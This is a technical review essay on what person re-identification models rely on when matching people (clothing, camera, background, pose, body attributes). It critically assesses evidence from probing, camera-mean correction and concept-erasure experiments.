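Nguyen and colleagues applied the method to a dataset of 388 people seen from a drone and from a fixed camera on a university campus. They kept the attribute head and the three losses, and expanded 15 annotated attributes into 88 yes/no labels. They wanted both to explain matches across such different viewpoints and to improve them. Adding the explainable network raised Rank-1 accuracy for all three backbones in both directions, from air to ground and from ground to air, but raised mAP in only two of the six cases. They show attention maps but report no measurement of the explanations, not even X-mAP.

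Published criticism of AMD has focused on practical limits. *A Quantitative Evaluation of the Expressivity of BMI, Pose and Gender* (2025) objects that AMD depends on metric distillation and suits only convolutional networks, and *AttriBE*, which extends that work, adds that it needs extra supervision. Nguyen and colleagues attached the same head to a vision transformer, which weakens the objection about convolutional networks. The need for extra supervision matters more, because the 26 maps get their names only from the attribute labels.

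## What do re-identification models actually rely on?

AMD can divide a distance only among the attributes on its list. A list of garments and colours may be enough if match scores depend almost entirely on clothing. But if the camera or the background also affects the scores, the explanation will leave out that effect.

### The same people in other clothes

The simplest way to test whether a model relies on clothing is to have people change clothes. PRCC, a dataset of 33,698 images, shows 221 people in two outfits each. Cameras A and B recorded each person in one outfit in different places, and camera C recorded them in the other outfit on another day. Searching camera A's images with queries from camera B measures a model's accuracy when clothes stay the same, and using queries from camera C measures it when they change.

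TransReID, a vision transformer from 2021, ranks the right person first for 100% of queries when the person's clothes stay the same and for 46.6% when they change, according to *DIFFER* (Liang and Rawat, 2025). *Identity-aware Feature Decoupling Learning for Clothing-change Person Re-identification* (Xu, Li and Niu, 2025) and *Two-Stage Prompt Learning* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) report similar drops for other models.

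| Model | Type | Same clothes, Rank-1 (%) | Changed clothes, Rank-1 (%) | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCB | standard | 99.8 | 41.8 | Xu and colleagues |
| TransReID | standard | 100 | 46.6 | Liang and Rawat |
| CLIP-ReID | standard, pretrained on images with text | 100 | 61.5 | Xiao and colleagues |
| CAL | trained to discard clothing cues | 100 | 55.2 | Liang and Rawat |
| DIFFER | trained to discard clothing and hair cues | 99.9 | 68.5 | Liang and Rawat |
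| SPT+ASE | takes contour sketches as input | 64.2 | 34.4 | Xu and colleagues |

The test set has 71 people, so guessing would put the right one first about 1.4% of the time. TransReID does far better than that when people change clothes, so it also relies on cues that remain after a change of outfit. But it puts the right person first less than half as often as it does when clothes stay the same.

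Some of the drop in accuracy may have nothing to do with clothes, because going from camera B to camera C also changes the camera, the day and perhaps the hairstyle. There is also an error in the other direction, because some people changed only part of their outfit, which makes the changed-clothes figure too high. Xiao and colleagues show one person who changed their top but not their trousers.

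PRCC's training set contains 150 people in 300 outfits, so training on it already rewards a model somewhat for ignoring clothes. Market-1501 has no clothing changes, so a model trained on it probably relies on clothing more than the table suggests.

Models also differ in how much they rely on clothing and hair. Liang and Rawat trained DIFFER's network without the part that discards these cues, and it still scored 65.1% on people who had changed clothes. Most of DIFFER's lead over TransReID therefore comes from its larger pretrained network, and removing the cues adds only 3.4 points.

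Ordinary accuracy figures can hide a model's reliance on clothing. Xiao and colleagues also tested CLIP-ReID with the search reversed, using camera A's images as queries and a single gallery of images from cameras B and C. Its Rank-1 accuracy was 99.5%, presumably because an image in the same outfit nearly always came first. An operator who looked only at the top result would have no sign that accuracy falls to 61.5% when no image in the same outfit is available.

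A perfect same-clothes score doesn't prove that a model used the clothes. CAL, the method of *Clothes-Changing Person Re-identification with RGB Modality Only* (2022), treats every outfit of every person as a separate class. It trains a classifier to recognise the outfits and then trains the main network to make that classifier fail. CAL still scores 100% on the same-clothes half of the PRCC dataset. Either some clothing information survives the training, or that half is easy enough to solve without it.

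Xiao and colleagues' own model gives a cleaner comparison because it takes a short text prompt stating whether clothes have changed. They deliberately supplied the wrong prompt without changing the images or trained weights. On PRCC, Rank-1 in changed clothes fell from 67.0% to 61.4%, while same-clothes Rank-1 stayed at 100%. On LTCC, a harder dataset in which people wear between 2 and 14 outfits, the wrong prompt lowered same-clothes mAP from 74.2% to 69.1%. So changing one word in the prompt changes how this model weighs clothing, and "both wear a red jacket" could explain a match better under one prompt than under the other.

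### Colour, texture or cut

A new outfit usually differs in colour, texture and cut at once, so we can't separate their effects using PRCC. The sketch-based model in the table receives no colour information, yet its accuracy falls from 64.2% to 34.4% when clothes change. Colour can't be the only reason that new clothes reduce accuracy, unless the change of camera and day caused that entire drop.

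Older work suggests that models rely more on colour. *Long-Term Cloth-Changing Person Re-identification* (2020), which introduced the LTCC dataset, trained one part of a network to encode clothing information and plotted its output for five people. Images in warm colours were grouped in one region and images in cold colours in another. A girl in a khaki dress appeared near a boy in pink shorts, although their clothes had little else in common. *Learning Shape Representations for Clothing Variations in Person Re-Identification* (2020) recoloured the clothes in Market-1501 images and reported that existing models were prone to errors on them.

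Recent experiments mostly remove or alter clothing during training and check whether accuracy in changed clothes improves:

- Xu and colleagues trained one branch of their model on images with the colour of the body removed and only the head and outline left. That branch guides a second one, which takes the full image. The finished model reached 65.3% Rank-1 on PRCC in changed clothes and 99.0% in unchanged clothes.
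- *Training-free Clothing Region of Interest Self-correction for Virtual Try-On* (2025) used an image generator to dress each person differently in every frame. Retraining SCNet, an existing model, on these images raised its accuracy on PRCC, LTCC and a synthetic dataset.
- *MSP-ReID* (2026) erased part of the clothing and also gave people new hairstyles, to break what it calls a "hair shortcut".

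All three found improvements, which is good evidence that relying on appearance reduces accuracy when appearance changes. It is weaker evidence about the original models, because each experiment tests a new model trained on new images. The gains also depend on the baseline. Xu and colleagues' baseline scored 24.3% on PRCC, well below PCB's 41.8%, so their improvement of 41 points is weak evidence of how much a typical model depends on colour.

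Hair deserves more attention than it usually gets. Liang and Rawat trained versions of DIFFER that each discarded one kind of information. On PRCC, discarding hair raised Rank-1 accuracy from 66.7% to 68.4%, while discarding clothing raised it only to 67.3%. The differences are small, but if the model relied on clothes alone, discarding hair would not have helped more than discarding clothing.

Hardly any papers report how the match score changes when a person's clothes change. *Causality and "In-the-Wild" Video-Based Person Re-ID* (2025), a survey, does so in an illustration. After a clothing swap, the similarity falls from 0.77 to 0.73 in an ordinary model and from 0.73 to 0.69 in one designed to ignore clothes. Both scores fall by 0.04, although the caption describes the first as collapsing and the second as stable. If anything, the illustration suggests that clothing makes little difference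 to either score.

The office example relied on the finding in *What really matters for person re-identification?* that clothing colour had the largest effects on accuracy. That finding comes from an unusual model, which adds a small module for each attribute value to a frozen image network and uses the true attribute labels to select which modules are active. The experiment therefore measures how much a model's accuracy improves when it is given the colour of someone's top. An ordinary model that already made full use of colour might gain nothing from the label.

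Clothing is a major cue for every standard model in the table, and colour is probably a large part of it. We don't yet know how large, because no one has tested the effect of recolouring a garment while keeping its texture and cut. Training methods haven't removed this reliance on clothing. In *MINER*, Nir, Strugo and Shamir (2026) still describe clothing as dominating the visual signal when outfits change. They try to counter this by filling each training batch with different people who look alike and images of the same person in very different outfits.

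### Measuring camera bias

In the office example, a model could also have matched corridors instead of people. Song and colleagues tested for this by checking whether a model's embeddings group by camera. They clustered the embeddings without using identity or camera labels, then compared the clusters with the camera labels using normalised mutual information (NMI). On their scale, NMI is 0 if an image's cluster gives no information about its camera, and 100 if each determines the other.

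Even a perfect model would not always score 0. Some people walk past only some of the cameras, so knowing who is in an image gives some information about which camera took it. Song and colleagues therefore also calculated the NMI between cameras and true identities, which is the score of a model that clusters everyone correctly. A model's bias is the amount by which its score exceeds this baseline.

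The table gives their results for five models trained on MSMT17. Supervised models learn from identity labels, while unsupervised ones learn from groups they form themselves. The last two columns show mAP before and after a correction explained below.

| Model | Training | Bias on MSMT17 | Bias on Market-1501 | Bias on CUHK03-NP | mAP on MSMT17 (%) | mAP on Market-1501 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
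| CC | unsupervised | 32.5 | 17.1 | 17.6 | 29.8 → 32.2 | 22.5 → 30.0 |
| PPLR-CAM | unsupervised, uses camera labels | 26.7 | 14.3 | 13.7 | 42.2 → 41.3 | 28.4 → 34.5 |
| TransReID-SSL | unsupervised | 27.1 | 9.7 | 7.0 | 49.5 → 53.0 | 53.6 → 62.3 |
| TransReID | supervised, uses camera labels | 23.6 | 13.6 | 3.9 | 67.8 → 66.7 | 43.1 → 52.5 |
| SOLIDER | supervised | 21.3 | 7.3 | 1.6 | 77.1 → 77.0 | 72.4 → 79.2 |
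| True identities | | 19.2 | 6.4 | 0.1 | | |

CUHK03-NP is the clearest case because its people are spread almost evenly over two cameras. The true identities score 0.1 there, while CC scores 17.6 and SOLIDER only 1.6.

However, NMI rises somewhat when a model splits people's images into many small clusters, even at random, because a cluster of two or three images tends to come from few cameras. Part of CC's score may therefore reflect poor clustering in general, since its clusters also match the true identities less well than SOLIDER's. NMI also measures only how the embeddings are grouped, not how much the camera affects the ranking.

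### Subtracting the camera

The correction answers that second question. For each camera c, Song and colleagues take the embeddings of all its images and calculate their mean m_c and standard deviation σ_c, separately for every coordinate. They then replace each embedding f from that camera with

f̂ = (f − m_c) / σ_c

and rank the gallery again. The calculation needs to know which camera took each image, but not who is in it.

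A toy example with one coordinate and every standard deviation equal to 1 shows the effect. The query has the value 5.5 and comes from a corridor whose mean is 5.0. A stranger in a similar corridor, with a mean of 4.9, has the value 4.8. The right person appears in a car park, with a mean of 2.0, and has the value 2.5. Before the correction, the stranger is at a distance of 0.7 from the query and the right person at 3.0, so the stranger ranks first. Subtracting the means changes the three values to 0.5, −0.1 and 0.5. The stranger is now at a distance of 0.6 and the right person at 0, so the right person ranks first.

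On real data, the gains are large when the cameras are new to the model. On Market-1501, mAP rises by 9.4 points for TransReID and by 6.8 even for SOLIDER. SOLIDER's bias on that dataset is only 0.9 above that of the true identities, so a camera can considerably worsen a ranking while barely changing the clusters.

Song and colleagues also investigated why this subtraction works. They followed each person's average embedding from one camera to another and found that, in some coordinates, different people's embeddings moved in similar directions, so changing the camera was much like adding a fixed amount to those coordinates. In TransReID-SSL, centring (subtracting the mean without rescaling) only the 50 of 384 embedding dimensions whose means varied most between cameras gave about half of the total gain, while centring the 50 that varied least gave almost none.

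This intervention removes each camera's average offset from the embeddings without changing the network or the images, and correct images move up the ranking. The offset must have been contributing to the match scores, so the models were using it. A probe that could predict the camera from the embedding would show only that the embedding encodes the camera.

Centring in general seems to explain little of the gain. When Song and colleagues tested TransReID-SSL on CUHK03-NP, subtracting one mean for the whole dataset raised mAP from 27.2% to 27.8%, while subtracting a separate mean for each camera raised it to 34.7%. Differences in who passes each camera, such as staff in red uniforms near an entrance, are also unlikely to explain the whole gain. The mean m_c could capture these differences on Market-1501, but hardly on PersonX, a synthetic dataset with the same number of images of each person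 from every camera. TransReID's mAP still rose there, from 57.7% to 65.8%.

The supervised models gain nothing on MSMT17, whose cameras they saw in training, and TransReID loses about a point. CC, which is unsupervised, still gains 2.4 points. Unsupervised models learn from clusters of their own embeddings, and early in training most of CC's clusters contained images from just one camera, so the model was learning to treat "same camera" as "same person". Removing the camera offset before clustering and discarding the single-camera clusters raised CC's mAP on MSMT17 from 29.8% to 49.1%.

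The reassuring result for supervised models applies only if developers trained the model on images from the cameras now in use, or on very similar images. A ready-made model connected to an office building's cameras is closer to the case in the Market-1501 column.

### Brightness, sharpness and body angle

"Camera" covers several factors at once, and Song and colleagues tried to separate them. They sorted the CUHK03-NP images into equal groups by brightness and subtracted each group's mean, as they had done for cameras. They did the same for sharpness and image area, and accuracy improved in all three cases. Grouping by contrast made no difference, but the images already had almost identical contrast. The groups overlap slightly with the cameras, so some of the gain could come from the camera effect. However, dividing the images by both camera and area raised mAP by about 1.5 points more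 than dividing them by camera alone.

The result for sharpness fits a problem that *Coarse Attribute Prediction with Task Agnostic Distillation* (Pathak and Rawat, 2025) describes as familiar, which is that models group blurred and pixelated images together regardless of who is in them. When Pathak and Rawat trained a model to give degraded images embeddings close to those of clean ones, its Rank-1 accuracy on PRCC in changed clothes rose from 58.0% to 61.2%.

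For body angle, Song and colleagues labelled 4,387 Market-1501 images as front, back or side views.

| Correction | mAP (%) | Rank-1 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.3 | 76.0 |
| By body angle | 75.0 | 81.1 |
| By camera | 76.2 | 84.1 |
| By body angle and camera | 80.5 | 87.2 |

Correcting for body angle alone adds 6.7 points of mAP. Part of this gain comes from differences between cameras, since a camera facing a doorway records mostly fronts or mostly backs. But correcting for angle still adds 4.3 points after correcting for camera, so the model also judges images to be more similar because the people in them face the same way.

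Individual rankings had suggested this years earlier. Iodice and Mikolajczyk (2019), in *Person Re-identification with Bias-controlled Adversarial Training*, show a query for which a well-performing model ranked three strangers in the same pose as the query above the right person. In another example, strangers in front of the same background as the query rank near the top. They also point out that benchmarks leave out correct images from the query's camera. On a benchmark, a camera cue can therefore only worsen the ranking, because it moves up strangers but no correct images. In live use it also moves up correct images from the same camera, and the operator has no reason to question a correct match that comes with a plausible explanation.

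### Masked and swapped backgrounds

One can also test a model's reliance on the background directly, by changing the background and leaving the person unchanged. *On Background Bias in Deep Metric Learning* (2022) describes a test of this kind for embedding models in general. The test cuts out the object, pastes it onto one of a hundred stock photographs chosen at random, and measures how far retrieval accuracy falls, averaged over five runs.

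The clearest published numbers for re-ID come from a small student project. In *Person Re-Identification*, Chasmai and Banerjee (2022) blanked out the backgrounds of the test images in a dataset from a university course. The mAP fell from 98.5% to 69.8% for AlignedReID, from 95.1% to 75.2% for LA-Transformer, and from 68.4% to 64.8% for Centroids-ReID. They concluded that the models had partly overfitted to the background.

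A model that wasn't trained on images with blank backgrounds may also fail because such images differ from its training data. In the same study, AlignedReID's mAP was 76.7% when it was trained as well as tested on masked images. This difference would then account for about 7 of the 29 lost points. The other 22 reflect information that the mask removed, including any body parts it cut off by mistake. These numbers may be unreliable, because the Rank-1 figures are consistent with a test set of only 28 queries, and one model's reported Rank-5 accuracy is lower than its Rank-1 accuracy, which is impossible.

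More recent evidence is less direct. *Background Matters Too* (2025) trained a model to separate the person from the background. This raised mAP from 80.0% to 81.7% on DukeMTMC-reID and from 82.9% to 85.3% on CUHK03-NP. These modest gains suggest that the background does limited harm to a current model on familiar data. They don't measure how often the background helped, because correct matches that rely on it don't lower accuracy. Repeating the swap test on recent re-ID models, with realistic backgrounds and cameras they were not trained on, would be more informative and wouldn't be hard.

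### Cues that have no attribute

The standard labels for Market-1501 and DukeMTMC-reID describe the colour of clothing in detail but its cut only roughly, and they omit fabric, pattern and logos. They also omit the tint of the light, the background, brightness, sharpness, the size of the crop and the direction the person faces.

An explanation built only from these labels must either leave such influences out or credit them to a listed attribute. AMD credits them to listed attributes, because its shares have to add up to the whole distance. The resulting errors are probably systematic. Warm lamps shift every colour in the image, so their effect is likely to be credited to "red" or "yellow". Backpacks are easy to see from behind, so when two images match largely because of body angle, the explanation may be "both carry a backpack". These mistakes are hard to notice because the person often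 does have the credited attribute.

Adding "same background" and "same lighting" to the vocabulary would help, but someone would have to label them for each image, because the existing labels are per person. A longer vocabulary would still miss whatever its creators hadn't thought of. Metz, Hill and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting Human Body Representations in Deep Networks Trained for Person Identification*, found that embeddings reveal even which dataset an image came from, which few people would think to list. It would be safer to let an explanation leave part of the score unexplained.

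The camera correction provides a way to check individual matches using only camera labels and some stored images from each camera. In Song and colleagues' tests, correcting with five images per camera reduced accuracy, while using more than 25 improved it, and the benefit levelled off above 100. An operator's software could rank the gallery with and without the correction and flag any match that drops in rank when the correction is applied.

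The software should compare rankings for this, not just the match's score. In the toy example, the stranger's distance barely changed, from 0.7 to 0.6, because the two corridors have nearly the same offset, which mostly cancels out when subtracted from both images. The correction exposed the error only because it brought the right person's car park image closer. If the gallery contains no image of the right person from a different-looking place, the stranger still ranks first, and the explanation "both wear a red jacket" passes the check.

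## Does an attribute found in the embedding play a part in the match?

Song and colleagues took the camera's average effect out of the embeddings and ranked the gallery again, which showed that models use information about the camera when matching. Researchers who study attributes of the person, such as build or gender, usually don't run this kind of test. They show that the attribute can be read from the embedding, and sometimes conclude from this that the model uses it to match people.

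### Two ways to read an embedding

The simpler tool is a linear probe, typically a logistic regression that predicts an attribute such as gender from the embedding f. It learns a weight for each coordinate and an offset b, and predicts "man" when w · f + b is positive. If it predicts accurately on new images, men and women lie mostly on opposite sides of a flat boundary in the embedding space, and w is perpendicular to that boundary.

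Mutual information also covers relations that a flat boundary misses. It measures how much knowing the embedding F reduces uncertainty about the attribute A:

I(F; A) = H(A) − H(A | F)

H(A) is the entropy of the attribute, which is larger when its values are more varied. H(A | F) is the uncertainty about the attribute that remains given the embedding. If the attribute and embedding are independent, their mutual information is zero. For an attribute with two equally common values, it is at most ln 2 ≈ 0.69.

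A direct calculation is impractical for embeddings with hundreds of coordinates, so researchers estimate the quantity with Mutual Information Neural Estimation (MINE). A small network T takes an embedding and an attribute value and outputs a number. Training maximises

V = mean of T(f, a) over true pairs − ln(mean of exp T(f, a′) over shuffled pairs)

A true pair joins an image's embedding to that image's attribute value, and a shuffled pair joins it to a value from another image. V can rise above zero only if T gives true pairs higher numbers than shuffled ones, which it can do only if the embedding contains information about the attribute. Apart from sampling error, V is a lower bound on the true mutual information.

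If the two genders are equally common and the embedding reveals gender perfectly, T could output 5 when the embedding and the gender agree, and a huge negative number when they don't. The first term is 5. Half the shuffled pairs agree by chance, so the second term is ln(½ × e⁵) = 5 − 0.69, and V reaches its maximum of 0.69.

Neither method involves a query, a gallery or a match score.

### Body mass index in three models

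Pal, Huang and Chellappa applied MINE to re-ID in *A Quantitative Evaluation of the Expressivity of BMI, Pose and Gender*, and extended the work in *AttriBE* (April 2026). They used 704,999 frames of 2,077 people from BRIAR, a dataset filmed partly from drones and at distances of up to a kilometre. They computed the MINE estimate, which they call "expressivity", for gender, body mass index (BMI), yaw (which way the person is turned) and pitch (the up-or-down angle). The table shows expressivity at the final layer of three transformer models.

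| Model | BMI | Pitch | Gender | Yaw | Rank-1 on BRIAR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PFD | 1.23 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 32.92 |
| DC-Former | 0.68 | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 27.98 |
| SemReID | 0.57 | 0.27 | 0.16 | 0.01 | 34.84 |

The attributes rank in the same order in all three models: BMI, pitch, gender, yaw. The 2025 abstract describes BMI's top rank as "indicating its dominant role in recognition".

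The four attributes have different maximum scores, which is a problem for this inference. BRIAR's 887 men and 1,190 women give gender an entropy, and so a maximum score, of about 0.68, if both contribute images in proportion to their numbers. PFD's gender score of 0.43 is 63% of that maximum. BMI is continuous and has a much higher maximum. If it took 100 equally common values, the maximum would be ln 100 ≈ 4.6, and PFD's BMI score of 1.23 would be 27% of it. On that assumption, gender would rank above BMI in all three models when scores are measured relative to their maximums. Pal and colleagues acknowledge in their conclusion that entropy and the distribution of labels may distort comparisons between attributes.

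The differences between models don't support the inference either. SemReID has the lowest score on every attribute and the best Rank-1 accuracy, while PFD has more than twice SemReID's BMI score and is less accurate. Three models that differ in many ways can't settle the question, but if recognition depended heavily on BMI, higher BMI scores would probably go with higher accuracy.

The scores also change with depth. In SemReID, BMI rises from 0.10 in layer 2 to 0.57 in layer 12, while yaw peaks at 0.07 in layer 9 and falls to 0.01. In PFD, yaw climbs to 0.76 in layer 6 and ends at 0.41. SemReID's yaw score also falls during training, from 0.25 after the first epoch to almost nothing after the third. The fall in yaw makes sense because training rewards a model for placing front and side views of the same person together.

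Each layer computes its output from the previous one, so a later layer can't contain more information about the person than the complete output of an earlier layer. The estimate for BMI therefore rises either because the features under study are only part of each layer's output, or because later layers encode BMI in a form that a small network can extract more easily. Neither explanation means that BMI has a growing influence on the match.

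### Any fixed fact about a person is in there

BMI hardly changes between images of the same person, which creates a more basic difficulty. *TEMPER* (Öztürk, Krivokuća Hahn and colleagues, 2026) sets it out formally for face recognition. Suppose an attribute A has one value per person. If the embedding F determines who the person is, it also determines the attribute. H(A | F) is then zero, and the mutual information between A and F equals H(A), its maximum.

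This argument does not depend on how the model recognises people. A perfect re-ID embedding would identify each person, so it would contain complete information about their BMI and the last digit of their passport number. Ranking such attributes by their mutual information with the embedding would only order them by how varied they are.

A model could recognise four people by the logos on their jackets and give them embeddings of 1, 2, 3 and 4. Suppose their BMIs are 22, 31, 25 and 40. Anyone with a list matching the four embeddings to BMIs could then read BMI from the embedding without error, and the mutual information between the two would be ln 4 ≈ 1.39. But the embedding wouldn't change if one of the four gained 20 kilos, because it depends only on the logo.

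*AttriBE* contains a demonstration of this effect, though it has another purpose there. Its second dataset, IJB-MDF, shows 251 people in visible and infrared video. To get a reference scale, Pal and colleagues gave each person an arbitrary number and treated it as an attribute. It scored between 4 and 6, while the strongest real attributes, BMI and pitch, levelled off at about 2 to 2.5. By the reasoning of the 2025 abstract, the arbitrary number would have the dominant role in recognition. (The highest possible value for 251 people is ln 251 ≈ 5.5, so the top of that range also suggests that the estimator sometimes overshoots.)

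Any model that separates people, whether by build, face or shoes, should therefore produce roughly this ranking, with BMI at the top and yaw at the bottom. *AttriBE* drops the phrase about a dominant role from its abstract and warns against comparing attributes too confidently. But it still concludes that identity representations "rely heavily" on structural cues, although its method can't test whether the model uses those cues.

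### Probes tested on new people

In the example with the logos, reading BMI from the embedding required a list of the four people. That list doesn't give the BMI of a fifth person, whose logo gives them an embedding of 2.5. A probe that works on people outside its training data must therefore rely on something more general than a list.

Pal and colleagues' published algorithm fits MINE to a set of images and computes the score on the same set, so it has no safeguard against memorising. The modest scores suggest that T didn't memorise many of the 2,077 people, but they can't show how much of the BMI score comes from memorising.

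Metz and colleagues did split their data by person. They studied four networks, two transformers and two based on ResNet, all trained on the same core collection of 1.9 million images of 4,788 people. They trained a logistic regression probe to predict gender on half the people from each of three datasets and tested it on the other half. The probe could predict gender from all four networks' embeddings. So these embeddings differ between men and women in a consistent way that extends to people the probe wasn't trained on, which the argument about fixed attributes can't explain on its own.

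Metz and colleagues used the same split to predict which dataset an image came from. Each person appears in only one of the three datasets, so the dataset, like gender, is fixed for each person. The probe still worked on new people, so the embeddings contain some trace of the camera or the image quality. The viewpoint probe, which distinguished people walking towards the camera from people walking across its view, is weaker evidence because they split its data by image, so frames from one walking sequence may appear in both halves.

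Even when tested on new people, the gender probe may be detecting hair length or style of dress, which differ between men and women on average. Its accuracy also doesn't measure how much gender affects the match score.

Comparing networks does not help answer the second question, because two studies found conflicting patterns, either of which could seem persuasive alone. Metz and colleagues found that their more accurate networks retained more information about gender and viewpoint, but in the BRIAR study the most accurate model retained the least about every attribute.

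### Masked faces and deleted components

Metz and colleagues also tested how changing the images affects matching. They put a black box over every face that a detector found and compared accuracy with and without the boxes. Accuracy fell on most measures for all four networks on both datasets. The exception was BIDDS, one of the transformers, for which only mAP fell on PRCC. The drop was larger on HumanID, the harder dataset, and larger for the less accurate networks. Rank-1 and mAP fell more than measures that are less sensitive to the top of the ranking.

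So the networks use something in the face region, although nobody trained them on faces separately. Part of the drop may come from the black box itself, since such boxes are unusual in images. Covering the chest or the background with a box of the same size would have shown how much. Metz and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which blurring faces made almost no difference, but in five of its six datasets people never changed clothes. A model may need the face only when clothing doesn't help it match people. The face is another cue that the standard attribute labels omit.

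They also tested the reverse by giving the networks only the cropped faces. The networks identified people with some success, and on one measure BIDDS beat a network trained for face recognition. This shows that the networks can recognise people by their faces, but not how much they rely on faces when the rest of the body is visible.

The third experiment changed the embeddings directly. Principal component analysis (PCA) ranks the directions along which embeddings vary, called components, from most variation to least. Metz and colleagues deleted the top components, which engineers usually keep, one after another. Rank-1 and mAP rose at first and fell only after they had deleted a great many. A version that used only the gallery to choose how many to delete raised Rank-1 in all but one case. On the DeepChange dataset, some networks improved by nearly 90% relative to their original accuracy,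 though the largest gain on HumanID was 10%.

Deleting the components improved the top of the ranking, so they must have been affecting match scores. But AUC, the chance that a matching pair scores better than a non-matching pair, fell somewhat. The top components may hold broad differences between groups of people, which would help a model reject most strangers but make it harder to choose among a few people who look alike.

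Gender or the source dataset would fit that description, but Metz and colleagues didn't check what the deleted components encode. Their deletions show that the networks use certain directions, but those may not be the directions in which the probes found attributes. Deleting the direction that the gender probe found and then ranking the gallery again would test whether the networks use gender to match people.

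### Erasing an attribute

Researchers call this concept erasure. In its simplest form, it takes the probe's direction w, scaled to length one, and removes each embedding's component along it:

f̃ = f − (w · f) w

For two embeddings q and g, the squared distance changes from ‖q − g‖² to

‖q̃ − g̃‖² = ‖q − g‖² − (w · (q − g))²

No later layer processes the edited embedding, so the subtracted term is exactly what the direction w contributed to the squared distance. If the squared distance is 1.20 and the two embeddings differ by 0.30 along w, the direction accounts for 0.09 of it, or 7.5%.

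The direction may represent more than gender. Suppose one coordinate tracks shoulder width and another hair length, and the gender probe finds w = (0.6, 0.8). Two women with equally broad shoulders differ by 1 in hair length, so their squared distance is 1. Erasing the gender direction reduces it to 1 − 0.8² = 0.36. This removes 64% of the squared distance between two people of the same gender, because hair length is correlated with gender in the data. If accuracy then falls, the loss of hair-length information could be the entire cause.

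*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) says the method assumes, among other things, that the erasure procedure removes the target information and leaves everything else unchanged. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) calls these two requirements completeness and selectivity.

Better formulas limit the damage. The current standard comes from *LEACE* (2023), which changes the embeddings as little as possible while guaranteeing that no linear classifier can detect the attribute:

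f̃ = f − W⁺ P W (f − μ)

Here μ is the average embedding. W rescales the space so that all directions vary equally and independently, P picks out the directions in which the rescaled embeddings are correlated with the attribute, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. This makes the average embedding of each group the same. For an attribute with two values, this removes a single direction, but it still removes whatever part of hair length lies along it.

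Even with a good formula, a drop in accuracy needs to be compared with the drop from deleting random directions. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) shows why, using a language model that predicted words with 94.1% accuracy. An older erasure method removed information about grammatical relations by deleting hundreds of directions, and accuracy fell to 8.7%. Deleting the same number of random directions lowered it even further, to 4.7%, so the first drop was not good evidence that the model used the grammatical information. With LEACE, accuracy fell to 86.8%, compared with 93.7% for random directions, so the information did matter, but far less than the drop to 8.7% suggested.

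These controls need some adapting for re-ID:

- A random direction in a 2,048-number embedding contains very little of the variation, so deleting it will hardly ever matter. A fairer comparison would delete a direction along which embeddings vary as much as they do along the attribute's.
- Dobrzeniecka and colleagues also give the erased labels back to the model, to see whether performance recovers. In re-ID it would recover even if the model had never used the attribute, because labels that are fixed per person help to identify people.
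- *Amnesic Probing* expects the removal of a useful property to hurt the task. The deleted components in Metz and colleagues' study influenced matches and hurt accuracy, so a test for re-ID should record changes in scores and rankings in either direction.

### What erasure does to face recognition

This test has been done in face recognition, which also compares embeddings. Öztürk and colleagues compared many ways of removing gender from stored face embeddings to protect privacy. In the table, the true match rate is the share of matching pairs that the system accepts when it wrongly accepts one non-matching pair in a thousand. The gender columns show the classifier's balanced accuracy on people who were not in its training data, where chance is 50%.

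| Embeddings | True match rate (%) | Gender, linear classifier (%) | Gender, best classifier (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 512 numbers | 97.6 | 65.1 | 96.0 |
| After LEACE | 97.6 | 48.0 | 96.0 |
| Top 22 principal components only | 82.3 | 52.3 | 58.4 |
| After TEMPER | 82.4 | at most 52.5 | at most 52.5 |

LEACE removed the gender information that a linear classifier could use, and matching didn't suffer at all. A nonlinear classifier could still recover gender from 96% of the faces, but someone who had tried only a linear one might have concluded that gender was gone and that the system had never needed it. The result shows that the information LEACE removed contributes almost nothing to matching in this system, but it doesn't show how much the remaining gender information contributes.

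Information can survive linear removal because groups with the same average may still occupy different places. If women sit at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and men at (1, −1) and (−1, 1), both averages are (0, 0). Logistic regression cannot tell these two groups apart, but a small neural network can do so easily. *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (2022) found the same pattern in word embeddings, where nonlinear classifiers still predicted gender with over 90% accuracy after linear removal.

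TEMPER, the method that Öztürk and colleagues propose, brings even the best gender classifier close to chance, and the match rate falls by 15 points. Keeping only the top 22 principal components lowers the match rate by the same amount, although that procedure does not use gender information. Much of TEMPER's loss may therefore come from compressing the embeddings, since it also reduces the number of dimensions. Their formal argument also suggests that the loss does not measure gender's contribution to matching, since it implies that complete removal would damage identification even in a system that had never used gender to match anyone.

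*SCOUT* (2026) breaks face embeddings into many sparse features instead of using a single direction. It links some of these features to concepts that a user names, changes them one at a time, and reconstructs a face from each edited embedding to show what changed. If "beard" and "man" turn out to have separate features, this could reduce the problem with correlated attributes. To explain matches, one would also need to record how each edit changes the match score.

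### Erasure in re-identification

Nobody seems to have published an erasure test on a fixed re-ID model. The nearest work, *Learning Instance-Adaptive Low-Rank Orthogonal Subspaces for Clothes-Changing Person Re-Identification* (Kim and Kim, 2026), applies the idea during training. It derives 16 clothing directions from written descriptions of people's clothes, and a small network adjusts them for each image. It then penalises the main model for the share of the embedding's squared length that lies in those directions. Adding the penalty raised Rank-1 in changed clothes from 70.6% to 74.4% on PRCC and from 52.2% to 56.1% on LTCC.

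When the model was trained without the penalty, their plot of its LTCC embeddings showed images grouped mainly by clothing colour and general appearance. This grouping and the gain in accuracy make it likely that the clothing directions were affecting the ranking. But like the earlier clothing experiments, this one tests a retrained model. Testing an existing model would require removing the directions from its embeddings without changing its weights.

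Such a test needs only stored embeddings and some labels. For jacket colour on Market-1501, one could fit LEACE on the training identities and apply it to the test set. The dataset's labels are per person, so the fit would rest on 751 people rather than thousands of independent images, and the direction for a colour that only a few of them wore would be unreliable.

Erasing the direction for an attribute can't test the explanation "both wear a red jacket", even if the direction is reliable. Suppose w is the direction for redness, the query has the value 0.30 along it and the gallery image 0.28, and their squared distance is 0.50. Erasing w subtracts only (0.30 − 0.28)² = 0.0004 from that distance, because the two images have nearly the same redness value. The same would happen in a model that used only colour to match people.

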